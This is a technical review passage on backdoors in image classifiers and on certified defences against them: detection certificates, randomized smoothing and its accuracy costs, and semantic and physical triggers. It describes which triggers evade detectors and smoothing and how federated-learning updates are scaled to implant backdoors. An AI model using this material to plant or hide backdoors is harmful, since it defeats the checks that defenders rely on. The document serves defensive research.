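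The defender picks one example from each of the K classes, adds noise to it many times and records the share of noisy copies that get each label. The defender then averages each label's share over the K examples, and the largest average is the "local dominant probability". In a model without a backdoor, most noisy copies of each example keep its label, so every label's average is close to 1/K. A backdoor with a short, stable trigger causes more noisy copies from all the classes to get the attacker's label, which raises the largest average.

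To decide how high is suspicious, the defender trains up to 100 honest models with the same architecture as the suspect one on the clean examples and calculates the same number for each. From these the defender sets a threshold s. Xiang and colleagues prove that the detector will catch a backdoor if

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)).

Here Δ is the largest ℓ2 distance the trigger moves any of the K examples, and π is the smallest share of noisy copies that keep the attacker's label when the trigger is present. The formula applies the smoothing certificate in reverse, using the votes around the triggered picture to calculate how many of them must remain around the clean one.

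The CIFAR-10 experiments used σ = 1.14. If s is 0.4 and 99 per cent of noisy copies keep the attacker's label, the guarantee covers triggers up to a length of 2.9. If only 60 per cent keep it, the limit falls to 0.6. A trigger that resists noise is therefore easier to catch, as long as it is short.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on faint random patterns with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.75. They trained 50 backdoored models for each data set and kept only attacks that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. A separate experiment used three types of visible or blended trigger, including square patches like those of Gu and colleagues, with 20 models per type and data set. Each table cell gives the percentage of backdoored models that the detector caught, followed by the percentage that the theorem guaranteed it would catch.

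| Data set | Faint patterns, length up to 0.75: caught / guaranteed | Square patches: caught / guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100 / 98 | 90 / 15 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100 / 84 | 95 / 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98 / 98 | 75 / 25 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 72 / 40 | not tested |

In the first experiment, the false alarm rate on models without a backdoor ranged from zero on the first two data sets to 10 per cent on TinyImageNet. In the second, it reached 25 per cent on CIFAR-10. The detector still detected most of the patches, but the guarantee covered far fewer of them. Xiang and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the size of the patch triggers.

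The detector failed on WaNet, an attack that warps each picture slightly and differently, because the attack's triggers are too fragile under noise to raise the local dominant probability. But when Xiang and colleagues used smoothing, taking a majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies, even a small σ sharply reduced the attack's success, with a negligible loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

They argue from results like these that detection certificates and robustness certificates complement each other. A backdoor strong enough to resist noise should be detectable, and a defence should be able to disable one too weak to detect. They hope the two kinds of certificate may together cover every possible attack.

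This hope is sensible for short triggers but less so for distant ones, because both certificates guarantee little beyond a few σ. A patch that moves the picture by 5.2 and keeps its label under noise can lie outside the range of both. The detector also examines only one random example per class, so it would almost certainly miss a corrupted region around a single chosen input. The theorem covers only backdoors with one trigger and one target label.

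### How far do undetectable triggers move an input?

A backdoor that no efficient test can find must also evade this detector. One with a single target label can either be fragile under noise, like the signature backdoor, in which case smoothing has a good chance of disabling it, or use a distant trigger. Three constructions from 2026 show how much the distances vary, and that distance alone does not determine what smoothing can do.

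In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a backdoor in the final layers of an already trained image classifier. They search for a faint pattern that makes the unchanged earlier layers produce a strong signal in a secret direction. They then alter the final layers so that this signal leads to the attacker's label. Random noise in the weights hides the alterations, and detecting them is as hard as a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

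The pattern changes each brightness value by at most 24 of the 255 steps, but over 3,072 values these changes can add up to an ℓ2 distance of 5.2, the same as for the most extreme patch of three by three pixels. Certifying against the full distance would again take σ ≈ 1.4. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was between 93.5 and 99.6 per cent, depending on the type of network. On traffic signs it was between 61 and 75 per cent and varied widely between runs. We cannot tell from the distance whether moderate noise would disarm the pattern in practice. Choudhary and colleagues tested further training on clean data as a mitigation, but the attack on CIFAR-10 remained at least 99 per cent successful for two of the three network types.

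The trigger of Bogdanov and colleagues is much shorter. It adds or subtracts 1 at every entry of the input, so for a greyscale picture of 784 pixels the ℓ2 distance is √784 = 28 brightness steps, or 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1. Noise with σ = 0.25 can easily cover that. In their demonstration on pictures of clothing they enlarged the trigger for a bigger visual effect, but smoothing would not help against a short trigger either, because their backdoor makes two different inputs produce almost the same output. A smoothing certificate limits how much the outputs of two nearby inputs can differ but sets no minimum difference, so it cannot rule out a false match.

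*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, September 2026) builds one of the 2022 constructions with ordinary Python libraries. The model calculates many features of the input, typically 1,200. Each feature is a cosine wave that runs through the input space in a random direction, and the model's label is the sign of a weighted sum of these features. The supplier secretly chooses the waves so that adding one particular vector to any input shifts every wave by a whole number of cycles plus almost exactly half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every feature, and therefore the label.

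The secret vector has length 2√k, where k is the number of entries it changes. Collins and colleagues tried k from 5 to 40, which gives lengths from 4.5 to 12.6. In their main setting, inputs had 64 entries and the vector changed 10 of them, so its length was 6.3. With well-chosen parameters, the vector flipped the label of 99.9 per cent of held-out inputs, while a random false key flipped about half, the rate expected by chance.

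They did not test smoothing and list it as a natural next experiment, but the result is fairly predictable from the construction. A noisy copy of an input is itself an input, so adding the secret vector should flip the label of nearly every noisy copy. The majority vote would then reverse, and the smoothed model would return the opposite label, whatever σ the buyer has chosen.

This is consistent with the robustness bound in the 2022 theorem. If σ is large compared with the trigger, the bound forces the smoothed scores of the clean and triggered inputs close together. Because one score is the negative of the other here, both must then be near zero, so the votes are almost evenly split on every input. In the main setting, the model would reach that point long before σ approached 6.3. Each wave completes about eight cycles per unit of distance along its own direction. Noise with σ = 0.05 typically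 shifts the wave by 0.4 of a cycle, and averaging over that noise reduces each feature to about 4 per cent of its original size, while the trigger is still more than 120σ away. This is the extreme case that Goldwasser and colleagues warned about, where the noise destroys the classifier before stopping the backdoor.

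## What accuracy is lost by smoothing over larger distances?

A defender needs a larger certified radius to cover a more distant trigger, and this lowers accuracy for two reasons. First, strong noise hides what a picture shows. Second, if inputs from different classes lie close together, no classifier, with or without noise, can label them correctly and also certify large radii around them.

To prove this second limit, suppose a classifier correctly labels a picture of a bird and a picture of an aeroplane, and its label stays the same everywhere within a distance r of each. If the pictures were 2r apart or less, the picture halfway between them would lie within r of both and would need both labels. So the two pictures must be more than 2r apart.

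Let g be the distance between the two pictures and t the length of the trigger that the defender wants to cover.

- If t is less than g/2, a classifier can be correct on both pictures with a certified radius of t at each.
- If t is at least g/2 but less than g, a correct classifier can have that radius at only one of them.
- If t is more than g, a certified radius of t at the bird forces the label "bird" onto the aeroplane too.

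Pictures of different classes can be close together. For example, a 32 by 32 colour picture of a small bird and one of a small aeroplane, in the same place against the same sky, might differ by half the brightness range in all three colour channels over 50 pixels. They would then be √(150 × 0.25) ≈ 6.1 apart. To cover the colour patch from the previous section, which moves a picture by up to 5.2, they would need to be more than 10.4 apart.

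Methods that use no noise face the same limit. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose output cannot change by more than the input does. If such a network separates two classes by the sign of its output, an output of 0.8 cannot change sign when the input moves by less than 0.8. This certificate is exact and takes one run of the network instead of thousands. It also depends on the weights and not on how they were trained, so a buyer could in principle order such a network and check its weights. But even this network cannot classify both the bird and the aeroplane correctly with a certified radius of 5.2 around each.

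### The accuracy bound in numbers

The theorem that Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 allows smoothing to add an average error of up to 2Lσ√d, where L limits how fast the correct score changes and d is the number of entries in the input. Take d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5. The added error is then at most

2 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.1,

which looks harmless on a scale where the largest possible error is 2.

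But this noise level protects against only tiny changes. The theorem's other bound guarantees that two smoothed scores are within 1/4 of each other only if the inputs are at most 0.25 × 0.5/3.84 ≈ 0.033 apart. If each entry ranges from −1 to 1, changing a single entry from one extreme to the other moves the input by 2, about 60 times as far. Covering that change would require σ to be 2 × 3.84/0.25 ≈ 31, which would raise the error bound to about 6.2, three times the largest possible error.

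The theorem's loose constant is part of the problem. Calculating the overlap of the noise distributions exactly lowers the required σ to about 6.4 and the error bound to about 1.3. That bound is still useless, because a model that always answers 0 is never wrong by more than 1.

The condition on L is also stricter than it looks. The two most distant inputs in this range are 2√d = 200 apart, so the correct scores can differ by at most 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 over the whole range. A model that gave every input the midpoint of those scores would be wrong by at most 0.1, which is also the most error the bound allows smoothing to add at σ = 0.5. For any L and d on this scale, once σ reaches 0.5, the bound guarantees no more accuracy than a constant answer would achieve.

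These numbers are one instance of the example Goldwasser and colleagues use to illustrate their theorem. In that example, L = d^(−3/4) and σ = εd^(1/4), where ε is the error of the supplied model. The added error is then 2ε for every d, while the number of flipped entries needed for a substantial change in the smoothed score grows in proportion to √d. This growth rate is correct, but the constants are so unfavourable that, with ε = 0.05, the input needs about 140 billion entries before the theorem covers one flip, or about 260 million with the exact overlap. By comparison, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 entries.

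Goldwasser and colleagues say that, with this choice of L, the ground truth does not change drastically when fewer than d^(3/4) entries flip. But flipping k entries moves the input by 2√k, so even flipping all d entries changes the correct score by at most 2d^(−1/4), which approaches zero as d grows. The example therefore fits only tasks in which all inputs have nearly the same correct score.

2Lσ√d is only an upper limit on the loss of accuracy, so it doesn't prove that smoothing reduces accuracy at all. The actual loss for a given σ has to be measured.

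### What experiments have measured

Cohen and colleagues published the first large set of measurements in 2019. The table compares their certified accuracy with that of Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). Each figure is the accuracy, in percent, at the noise level that worked best for that radius.

| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2025 | ImageNet, 2019 | ImageNet, 2025 |
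|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 69.6 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 43 | 62.8 | 49 | 74 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 54.6 | – | – |
| 1.0 | 22 | 46.6 | 37 | 64 |
| 2.0 | – | – | 19 | 40 |
| 3.0 | – | – | 12 | 29 |

Most of the progress comes from cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, estimates the original picture, and an ordinary classifier labels the estimate. The estimates contain errors, so Hedayatnia and colleagues search for the noise that makes them hardest to classify and train the classifier on those estimates.

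The gains are largest at the larger radii. At radii of 0.25 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv, a training method from 2019, still does slightly better, with accuracies of 74.9 and 63.4 per cent. The recent figures also come from small samples of 500 test pictures for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. With 100 pictures, a result of 29 per cent is consistent with a true value from about 21 to 39 per cent.

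At a radius of 2.0 on CIFAR-10, the network in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reaches 12.5 per cent accuracy. Fully changing three colour pixels changes nine values, which moves a picture a distance of 3.0. The last row of the table therefore describes protection against a trigger of about three pixels in photographs of about 50,000 pixels.

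Stronger noise also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) smoothed one CIFAR-10 classifier with a denoiser at three noise levels. It labelled 86.6 per cent of clean pictures correctly at σ = 0.25, 73.5 per cent at 0.5 and 48.0 per cent at 1.0. With the weakest noise, certified accuracy was 35.3 per cent at a radius of 0.75 and zero at 1.0, because the largest radius that can be certified with 10,000 noisy copies of each picture is about 3.2σ, or 0.8 at this noise level. With the strongest noise, only 2.2 per cent of the pictures had certificates that reached a radius of 2.5.

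### A network that has never seen noise

The networks in the table were trained with noise, but a supplier's network may not have been. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) applied smoothing at σ = 0.5 to networks trained without noise. The majority vote was correct for 8.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes, and for 0.4 per cent of ImageNet pictures. Networks trained with noise scored 63.4 and 56.5 per cent.

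The buyer can make up much of this difference by placing a denoiser in front of the supplied model. The certificate still holds because it applies to the denoiser and model together as a single function. According to Hedayatnia and colleagues, an ImageNet classifier reached 62 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 this way without retraining, but only 13 per cent at 3.0. Those figures are a better guide for the buyer of a finished model than the 74 and 29 per cent in the table. A buyer with enough clean data could get closer to the table's figures by training the supplied model further.

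Denoising can take a lot of computation, because the denoiser has to process every noisy copy. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train a single network to denoise and classify in one step. Compared with an earlier diffusion method, this cut computation on ImageNet by a factor of 85 on average, and they report certified accuracy 5.3 per cent higher on average. But it requires training the network from scratch, so it does not help a buyer who already has a model.

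Lin and colleagues claim a much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 75.2 per cent at a radius of 1.0, from a network trained without noise. Their method replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation, calculates how noise would spread through it, and samples from a simple distribution fitted to the result instead of labelling noisy copies.

That claim conflicts with Lin and colleagues' own measurements. A radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 requires at least 97.7 per cent of the noisy copies to get the correct label. When they actually labelled noisy copies, using a network trained in the same way at the same σ, the correct label was the most common for only 8.4 per cent of the pictures. The 75.2 per cent therefore describes the approximation rather than the smoothed network. This matters especially when the supplier is untrusted, because a linear approximation around one input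 gives no information about a backdoor that begins a short distance away.

### Choosing the noise for each input

Using a single noise level for every picture may make some certified radii smaller than they could be. The pictures of the bird and the aeroplane can have different certified radii, as long as the radii add up to no more than the distance between the pictures. A picture far from every other class can therefore have a large radius, even though a picture near a boundary must have a small one.

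*Cert-SSBD* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to poisoned data. For each picture, the defence searches for the noise level that gives the largest margin between the top two labels. The rest follows the RAB method of Weber and colleagues, which takes a vote among models trained on noisy data. The usual certificate no longer applies, because it assumes that neighbouring inputs have the same noise level, and here they may not. The defence therefore stores the certified region of each input it processes and adjusts later regions so that they don't overlap with it.

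They report better certification than with fixed noise on several benchmarks. But as with RAB, the guarantee holds only if the attacker stays within a certified radius, so it still does not cover a distant trigger, or a short one added to enough pictures. Choosing σ well makes better use of the distance between classes but does not increase it.

Sun and colleagues object to earlier defences that store regions because how these defences treat an input depends on which inputs came before it, and because the defender cannot process inputs in parallel. They instead use a second smoothed model to choose σ for each input. The certified radius is the smaller of the distance within which the choice of σ cannot change and the distance within which the label cannot change at that σ.

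On CIFAR-10, this variable-noise method achieved certified accuracy 16 to 20 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best earlier variable-noise method at radii from 0.5 to 1.0. At a radius of 0.5, it reached 45.3 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent for fixed noise with σ = 0.5. At a radius of 2.0, it reached 6.7 per cent, while the same fixed noise reached zero. The variable method therefore covers a wider range of radii with one system but is not the best at every radius. On ImageNet at a radius of 2.0, it reached 17.0 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent for fixed noise with σ = 1.0.

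### Would larger pictures or another distance help?

ImageNet pictures tolerate more noise than CIFAR-10 pictures partly because they have more pixels. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels turns a picture of 224 by 224 into one of 32 by 32 and divides the noise by 7. But a patch that covers the same share of the picture also grows. The patch of 3 by 3 pixels becomes one of 21 by 21, which can move the picture by √1,323 ≈ 36. Covering it with 100,000 copies takes σ ≈ 9.5. Averaging reduces this to about 1.4, the same noise level as on the small picture.

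A faint pattern over the whole picture is small in ℓ∞ distance, which counts only the largest single change, but large in ℓ2 distance. Gaussian noise therefore cannot cover it with little loss of accuracy, even when the certificate is for ℓ∞. If every value can change by 8 of the 255 brightness steps, the ℓ2 distance is up to 1.7 on a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and 12.2 on one of 224 by 224. Covering the larger distance requires σ ≈ 3.2, more than three times the entire brightness range.

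In 2020, three groups showed that other kinds of noise cannot remove this dependence on size. Their results cover the ℓp distances, which are calculated by raising each difference to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. Setting p to 2 gives the Euclidean distance, and letting p grow to infinity gives ℓ∞.

- Kumar, Levine and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently for each pixel. For a broad class of such noise, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as d^(1/p − 1/2) when p is above 2. For ℓ∞ this means in proportion to 1/√d.
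- Blum, Dick and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution. If it protects every possible model at a fixed ℓ∞ radius, its average squared size must grow in proportion to d for almost all pixels.
- Yang, Duan and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, found a similar limit for any certificate that uses only the labels of noisy copies.

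These limits apply to plain smoothing because it treats the model as a closed box. Given the restriction in the third result, the limits need not apply to a certificate that also uses the structure of the network, as LipNeXt's does.

Distances with p below 2 avoid the shrinking radius but do little against patches. The ℓ1 distance, for example, is the sum of all the changes. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, smoothing with the uniform noise proposed by Yang, Duan and colleagues certified 29.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0. Fully changing three brightness values uses up that radius, and adding the white square of three by three pixels to a black-and-white digit moves it an ℓ1 distance of 9.

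### Small regions disappear first

Smoothing lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. Suppose all the pictures of one class lie inside a ball of radius ρ and another class surrounds it. Noise moves a picture at distance s from the centre to a distance of about √(s² + dσ²), because nearly all the noise is perpendicular to the line from the centre to the picture. Most of the noisy copies stay inside the ball only if this distance is less than ρ, so smoothing shrinks the class's region to a ball of radius √(ρ² − dσ²).

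For a CIFAR-10 picture, d is 3,072. If a class region is a ball of radius 20, smoothing shrinks it to radius 14.4 at σ = 0.25 and 4.9 at σ = 0.35. At σ = 0.37 the region disappears, and the smoothed model never returns that label. Real class regions are not balls, but Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that decision regions do shrink under smoothing, and that training with noise does not necessarily solve the problem. As a result, accuracy differs between classes, an effect that *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) also mentions in its review of earlier work.

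The same shrinking disarms fragile backdoors. But smoothing shrinks a small region whether an attacker planted it or it belongs to an unusual class, such as a traffic sign that differs from a common one in a single detail. Enough noise to erase the attacker's region may therefore also erase the unusual class.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a classification task in which making a model more robust makes it less accurate. Each input has one strong feature, which indicates the correct class 95 per cent of the time, and many features that are only weakly correlated with the class. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 or −0.03 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 1, adding them up identifies the class 99.9 per cent of the time.

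An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses the lean of all the weak features, and their sum then gives the wrong class 99.9 per cent of the time. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 hardly affects it, and a classifier that relies on it alone is 95 per cent accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can match both the sum's accuracy without an attack and the strong feature's accuracy under attack. In this example, any classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy is at most 19 per cent accurate under attack.

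Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on real pictures. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between pictures from different classes in several standard collections. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair is about 0.21 apart, while the attacks that researchers usually study change each pixel value by at most 0.031. A classifier that compares a picture's distances to the nearest example of each class could therefore be correct on all these pictures and robust to such attacks. They attributed the accuracy that robust networks lose in practice to the training methods.

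The two results are compatible. In the artificial task, shifting each weak feature by 0.06 covers the full distance between the centres of the two classes, so the attacker can move an input from one centre to the other. In the CIFAR-10 measurements, the attack covers only about a seventh of the gap between classes. Those measurements come from a finite set of pictures, and a larger set would probably contain closer pairs. A classifier that relies on stored examples may also do poorly on new pictures.

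For backdoors, the answer therefore depends on the trigger. The faint pattern of Choudhary and colleagues changes each value by at most 24 of the 255 steps, or 0.094, which is just under half the measured gap. An accurate classifier that is robust to this pattern could exist for those pictures, even though smoothing cannot certify that robustness at a tolerable noise level. A sticker that turns black pixels white has an ℓ∞ distance of 1, well over half the gap, so the separation between classes does not show that an accurate classifier could be robust to it.

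### When the label ought to change

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) questioned whether a larger radius is desirable wherever accuracy allows it. They altered handwritten digits until people read a different digit, while keeping the changes small enough that robust networks returned the old label. For some of these networks, the changes fell within the certified radius, so the certificate guaranteed the old label even though it was now wrong.

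Accuracy on ordinary test pictures may not reveal this mistake, since a collection of digits contains few pairs that differ only in the decisive stroke. The mistake can even raise certified accuracy, because a network that ignores the stroke gets a larger certified radius around the original digit, which is scored as a success.

A defender wants the model to ignore a backdoor trigger but still respond to meaningful changes of the same size. Adding a white square of three by three pixels to the black background of a handwritten 1 changes the image by a distance of 3. Adding a bar of ten white pixels at the top of the 1 changes the image by 3.2 and turns the 1 into a 7. A certified radius of 3.5 around the original image covers the square, but it also guarantees that the model will classify the 7 as a 1.

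## What if the trigger is something that belongs in the picture?

Someone has to add the white square to the picture of the handwritten 1. An attacker can instead choose a trigger that belongs in the picture, such as the colour of a car. This kind of trigger, called a semantic trigger, is part of what an input shows or says rather than a fixed pattern added to it, so an unaltered photograph can contain one.

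In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) planted backdoors of this kind in a CIFAR-10 classifier. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own private data, and a central server averages the changes they send back. The attacker controls one or a few participants and can also set the weights they submit, which gives more power than poisoning data alone but less than supplying the whole model.

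The attacker wanted the shared model to label certain cars "bird". CIFAR-10 already contains suitable photographs: 30 of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of vertically striped walls. For each feature, Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three photographs for testing and gave the rest to the attacker and none to the other participants. The attacker labelled these photographs "bird", trained on them together with ordinary pictures, and multiplied the resulting change to the model by 100 so that it would survive averaging across 100 participants.

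One malicious participant in one round immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100 per cent, without reducing accuracy on the ordinary task. The rate then fell gradually as the honest participants went on training. The striped wall stayed effective as a trigger for longer than the green paint, perhaps because the other participants had pictures that resembled green cars. The test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the three held-back photographs, so it shows that the backdoor works on a few new pictures, but not that it works on green cars in general.

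Once such a backdoor is in place, the attacker doesn't need to do anything more to trigger it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a road-sign model that mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Every car with that model would make the mistake at every billboard carrying the advertisement, without the attacker tampering with the billboards or the cameras.

### Sunglasses, stickers and scarves

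An attacker who wants to control when the backdoor activates can use an object instead. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 535 without any of these objects and the rest with one. They poisoned the training data of face-recognition networks so that the networks would mistake anyone wearing the object for a person the attacker chose.

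With a quarter of the training photographs poisoned, every object except the white tape and the earrings succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time on all three types of network. The white tape reached that level on two types but fell to 81 per cent on the third, and the earrings succeeded only 58 to 85 per cent of the time. The earrings did worse because of their position, as the networks made little use of anything beyond the face. When Wenger and colleagues edited the earrings onto the middle of the face, their success rate rose from 69 to 99 per cent.

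Wenger and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the training data, which is a lot, and had only ten volunteers. But the attacks remained highly effective when they added Gaussian noise to the test photographs, with a standard deviation of up to 60, or about 0.24 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. This was true even where the noise visibly lowered ordinary accuracy, especially for the two largest objects, the sunglasses and the bandana. Smoothing would therefore usually return the attacker's label, as with the corner patterns that Grosse and colleagues studied.

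Searching for the trigger worked no better. Neural Cleanse, a detector that looks for a small change that would make a network give every input the same label, flagged 10 per cent of the networks with a sunglasses backdoor and none of those with a bandana backdoor.

### A picture with no clean counterpart

A certificate for test inputs protects against a backdoor by linking the picture that arrived to its clean counterpart. It therefore works only if a clean counterpart exists, which depends on how the trigger got into the picture.

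*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes an attacker who uses an image-editing model to put black sunglasses on the person in an existing photograph, leaving everything else unchanged. The original photograph is the clean counterpart, but it is far from the edited one. If the sunglasses cover 2,000 pixels and change all three colour values by half the brightness range, the ℓ2 distance is √(6,000 × 0.25) ≈ 39. This is a distant trigger of the kind already discussed, and covering it with 100,000 noisy copies would require σ ≈ 10.

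Wenger and colleagues' volunteers put on real sunglasses before they were photographed, so no earlier file without the sunglasses exists. One can still imagine the same photograph without them.

When the trigger is a car's green paint, a photograph of a car that was green from the factory contains the trigger without anyone editing it. The photograph has no clean version, so the defender can't reason about a pair of images, one clean and one with the trigger added.

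The defender could try to make the missing picture by repainting the car. Suppose the car fills a third of a CIFAR-10 picture, about 340 pixels, and turning it from green to red changes two of the three colour values by half the range. The repainted picture is then at a distance of about 13 from the original, which would require σ ≈ 3.4. The defender would also have to know that the colour matters, rather than the stripes, the wall or the make of the car. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) illustrates another choice of trigger, a Southwest Airlines aeroplane, which the attacker labels "truck". Every photograph has many features that an attacker could have picked, and each would need a different counterpart.

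Smoothing still produces a certificate for the green car. If 99 per cent of its noisy copies at σ = 0.5 get the label "bird", every picture within a distance of 1.16 gets that label too. But all those pictures show the same green car, so the certificate guarantees only that they share the wrong label. The same was true of the tax filings of the favoured few. Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise to the attacker's training pictures to help the backdoor generalise, which also teaches the model to label noisy green cars as birds.

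Certificates that cover the training data are a partial exception. Nobody altered the test photograph, but somebody relabelled 27 training photographs of green cars, so the training set has a clean version with the same photographs correctly labelled. Bagging can provide a certificate that limits only the number of altered training examples, and this applies here without any bound on the trigger. But the defender has to run the training, so the certificate doesn't help someone who buys a trained model or a server that receives finished weights from strangers.

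### Smoothing over brightness instead of pixels

The best reply to this argument is to change what the noise varies, as Li, Weber and colleagues did in *TSS* (2020), short for Transformation-Specific Smoothing. They write a transformation as φ(x, α), where x is the picture and α is a short list of numbers, such as an angle of rotation or a change in brightness. They aim to guarantee that φ(x, α) gets the same label as x for every α in a stated range, however far apart the two pictures are in ℓ2 distance.

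Brightness is the easiest case. The defender makes many copies of the picture, changes the brightness of each by a random amount and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. Brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3, so an attacker who brightens the picture by b only shifts the defender's random amounts by b. Cohen and colleagues' overlap calculation then applies to b alone instead of to 150,000 pixel values.

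Suppose a defence classifies many copies of an image, each with a random brightness change drawn with a standard deviation of 0.4. If at least 84 per cent of the copies get the winning label, no brightness change of less than 0.4 can alter the answer. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.4 is an ℓ2 distance of about 155. To cover that distance with 100,000 copies, pixel noise would need a standard deviation of about 41.

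Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with other parameters. Brightness, contrast, Gaussian blur and sideways or vertical shifts qualify, and so does a combination of the four. The certificate for brightness assumes that pixel values can go beyond white and black. Real image files cut values off at those limits, which destroys detail that later darkening cannot restore.

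Rotation and scaling are harder because the pixels of the turned or resized picture fall between those of the original grid, and the computer has to interpolate. Rotating a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30. Li and colleagues handle this in three steps:

1. Rotate the picture by many closely spaced angles across the range and certify each rotated copy with ordinary pixel noise.
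2. Calculate an upper limit on the ℓ2 distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the nearest of these copies.
3. If all the copies get the same label and the limit is below their smallest certified radius, the label holds for the whole range.

Rotating a picture by 30 degrees moves it a long way, but neighbouring rotated copies are so close together that their certified regions overlap. The drawback is that the model has to work under pixel noise again. The table gives percentages for 500 ImageNet pictures. The undefended network classified 74.4 per cent of the clean pictures correctly.

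| Transformation | Range covered | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 40 per cent up or down | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Contrast | 40 per cent up or down | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 36 | 51.6 | 59.2 |
| Shift | up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 72.6 |
| Rotation | 30 degrees either way | 30.4 | 46.2 |
| Scaling | 30 per cent either way | 26.4 | 50.8 |

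The certificate for brightness reduces accuracy very little. The certificate for scaling reduces it more than the attack it guards against. When Li and colleagues attacked the undefended network by rescaling pictures, it still classified 49.8 per cent correctly, compared with 36.4 per cent for the smoothed network. But these networks had no backdoors, and a network with a backdoor that activates at a certain scale could do far worse.

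### Which way does the certificate run?

A certificate for a triggered picture can also cover the clean one only because ℓ2 distance is symmetric. Transformations are not always symmetric. For example, a picture can't be blurred by a negative amount. Brightness changes are symmetric, apart from the lost detail, because the defender's random changes both brighten and darken the picture.

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues drew the squared radius of the blur from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. Suppose blur is the trigger and the defender receives a picture that the attacker has blurred with a squared radius of 36. The defender can only blur it further. If the sharp original had been put to the vote, 97 per cent of its copies would have been less blurred than the picture that arrived, and the defender cannot check how the model labels those copies. Even a unanimous vote on copies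 of the blurred picture covers a squared radius of only 10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9. The table's certified accuracy is still valid for clean test pictures that an attacker then blurs, but a defender cannot use it to certify each suspicious picture as it arrives.

Rotation has a different weakness, because the vote is over pixel noise rather than angles. If a backdoor activates at 15 degrees, the copies at other angles will get a different label and the certificate will fail. The defender can see this failure, but the smoothed model may still return the attacker's label.

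### Why "contains a green car" is not a transformation

This kind of smoothing works if the defender can specify the transformation in advance and the transformation has only a few numerical parameters. Later work covers more transformations. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) includes gamma correction, another way of changing brightness. *GSmooth* (2022) covers zoom blur and pixelation by training a neural network to imitate them, and proves its bound for the imitation.

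The colour of a car could be added to the list. Suppose the defender can reliably find the paintwork in a photograph. Hue is a position on a colour circle, and turning it by 30 degrees and then by 60 is the same as turning it by 90. If the defender repaints the car in hues drawn evenly from the whole circle, the vote is the same whatever the car's original hue. Green covers at most about a third of the circle, so a backdoor that reacts only to green would be outvoted.

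That defence works because the defender has guessed the trigger. It does not protect against racing stripes or striped walls. On traffic signs, it would erase colours the model needs, which is the problem of excessive invariance from the previous section.

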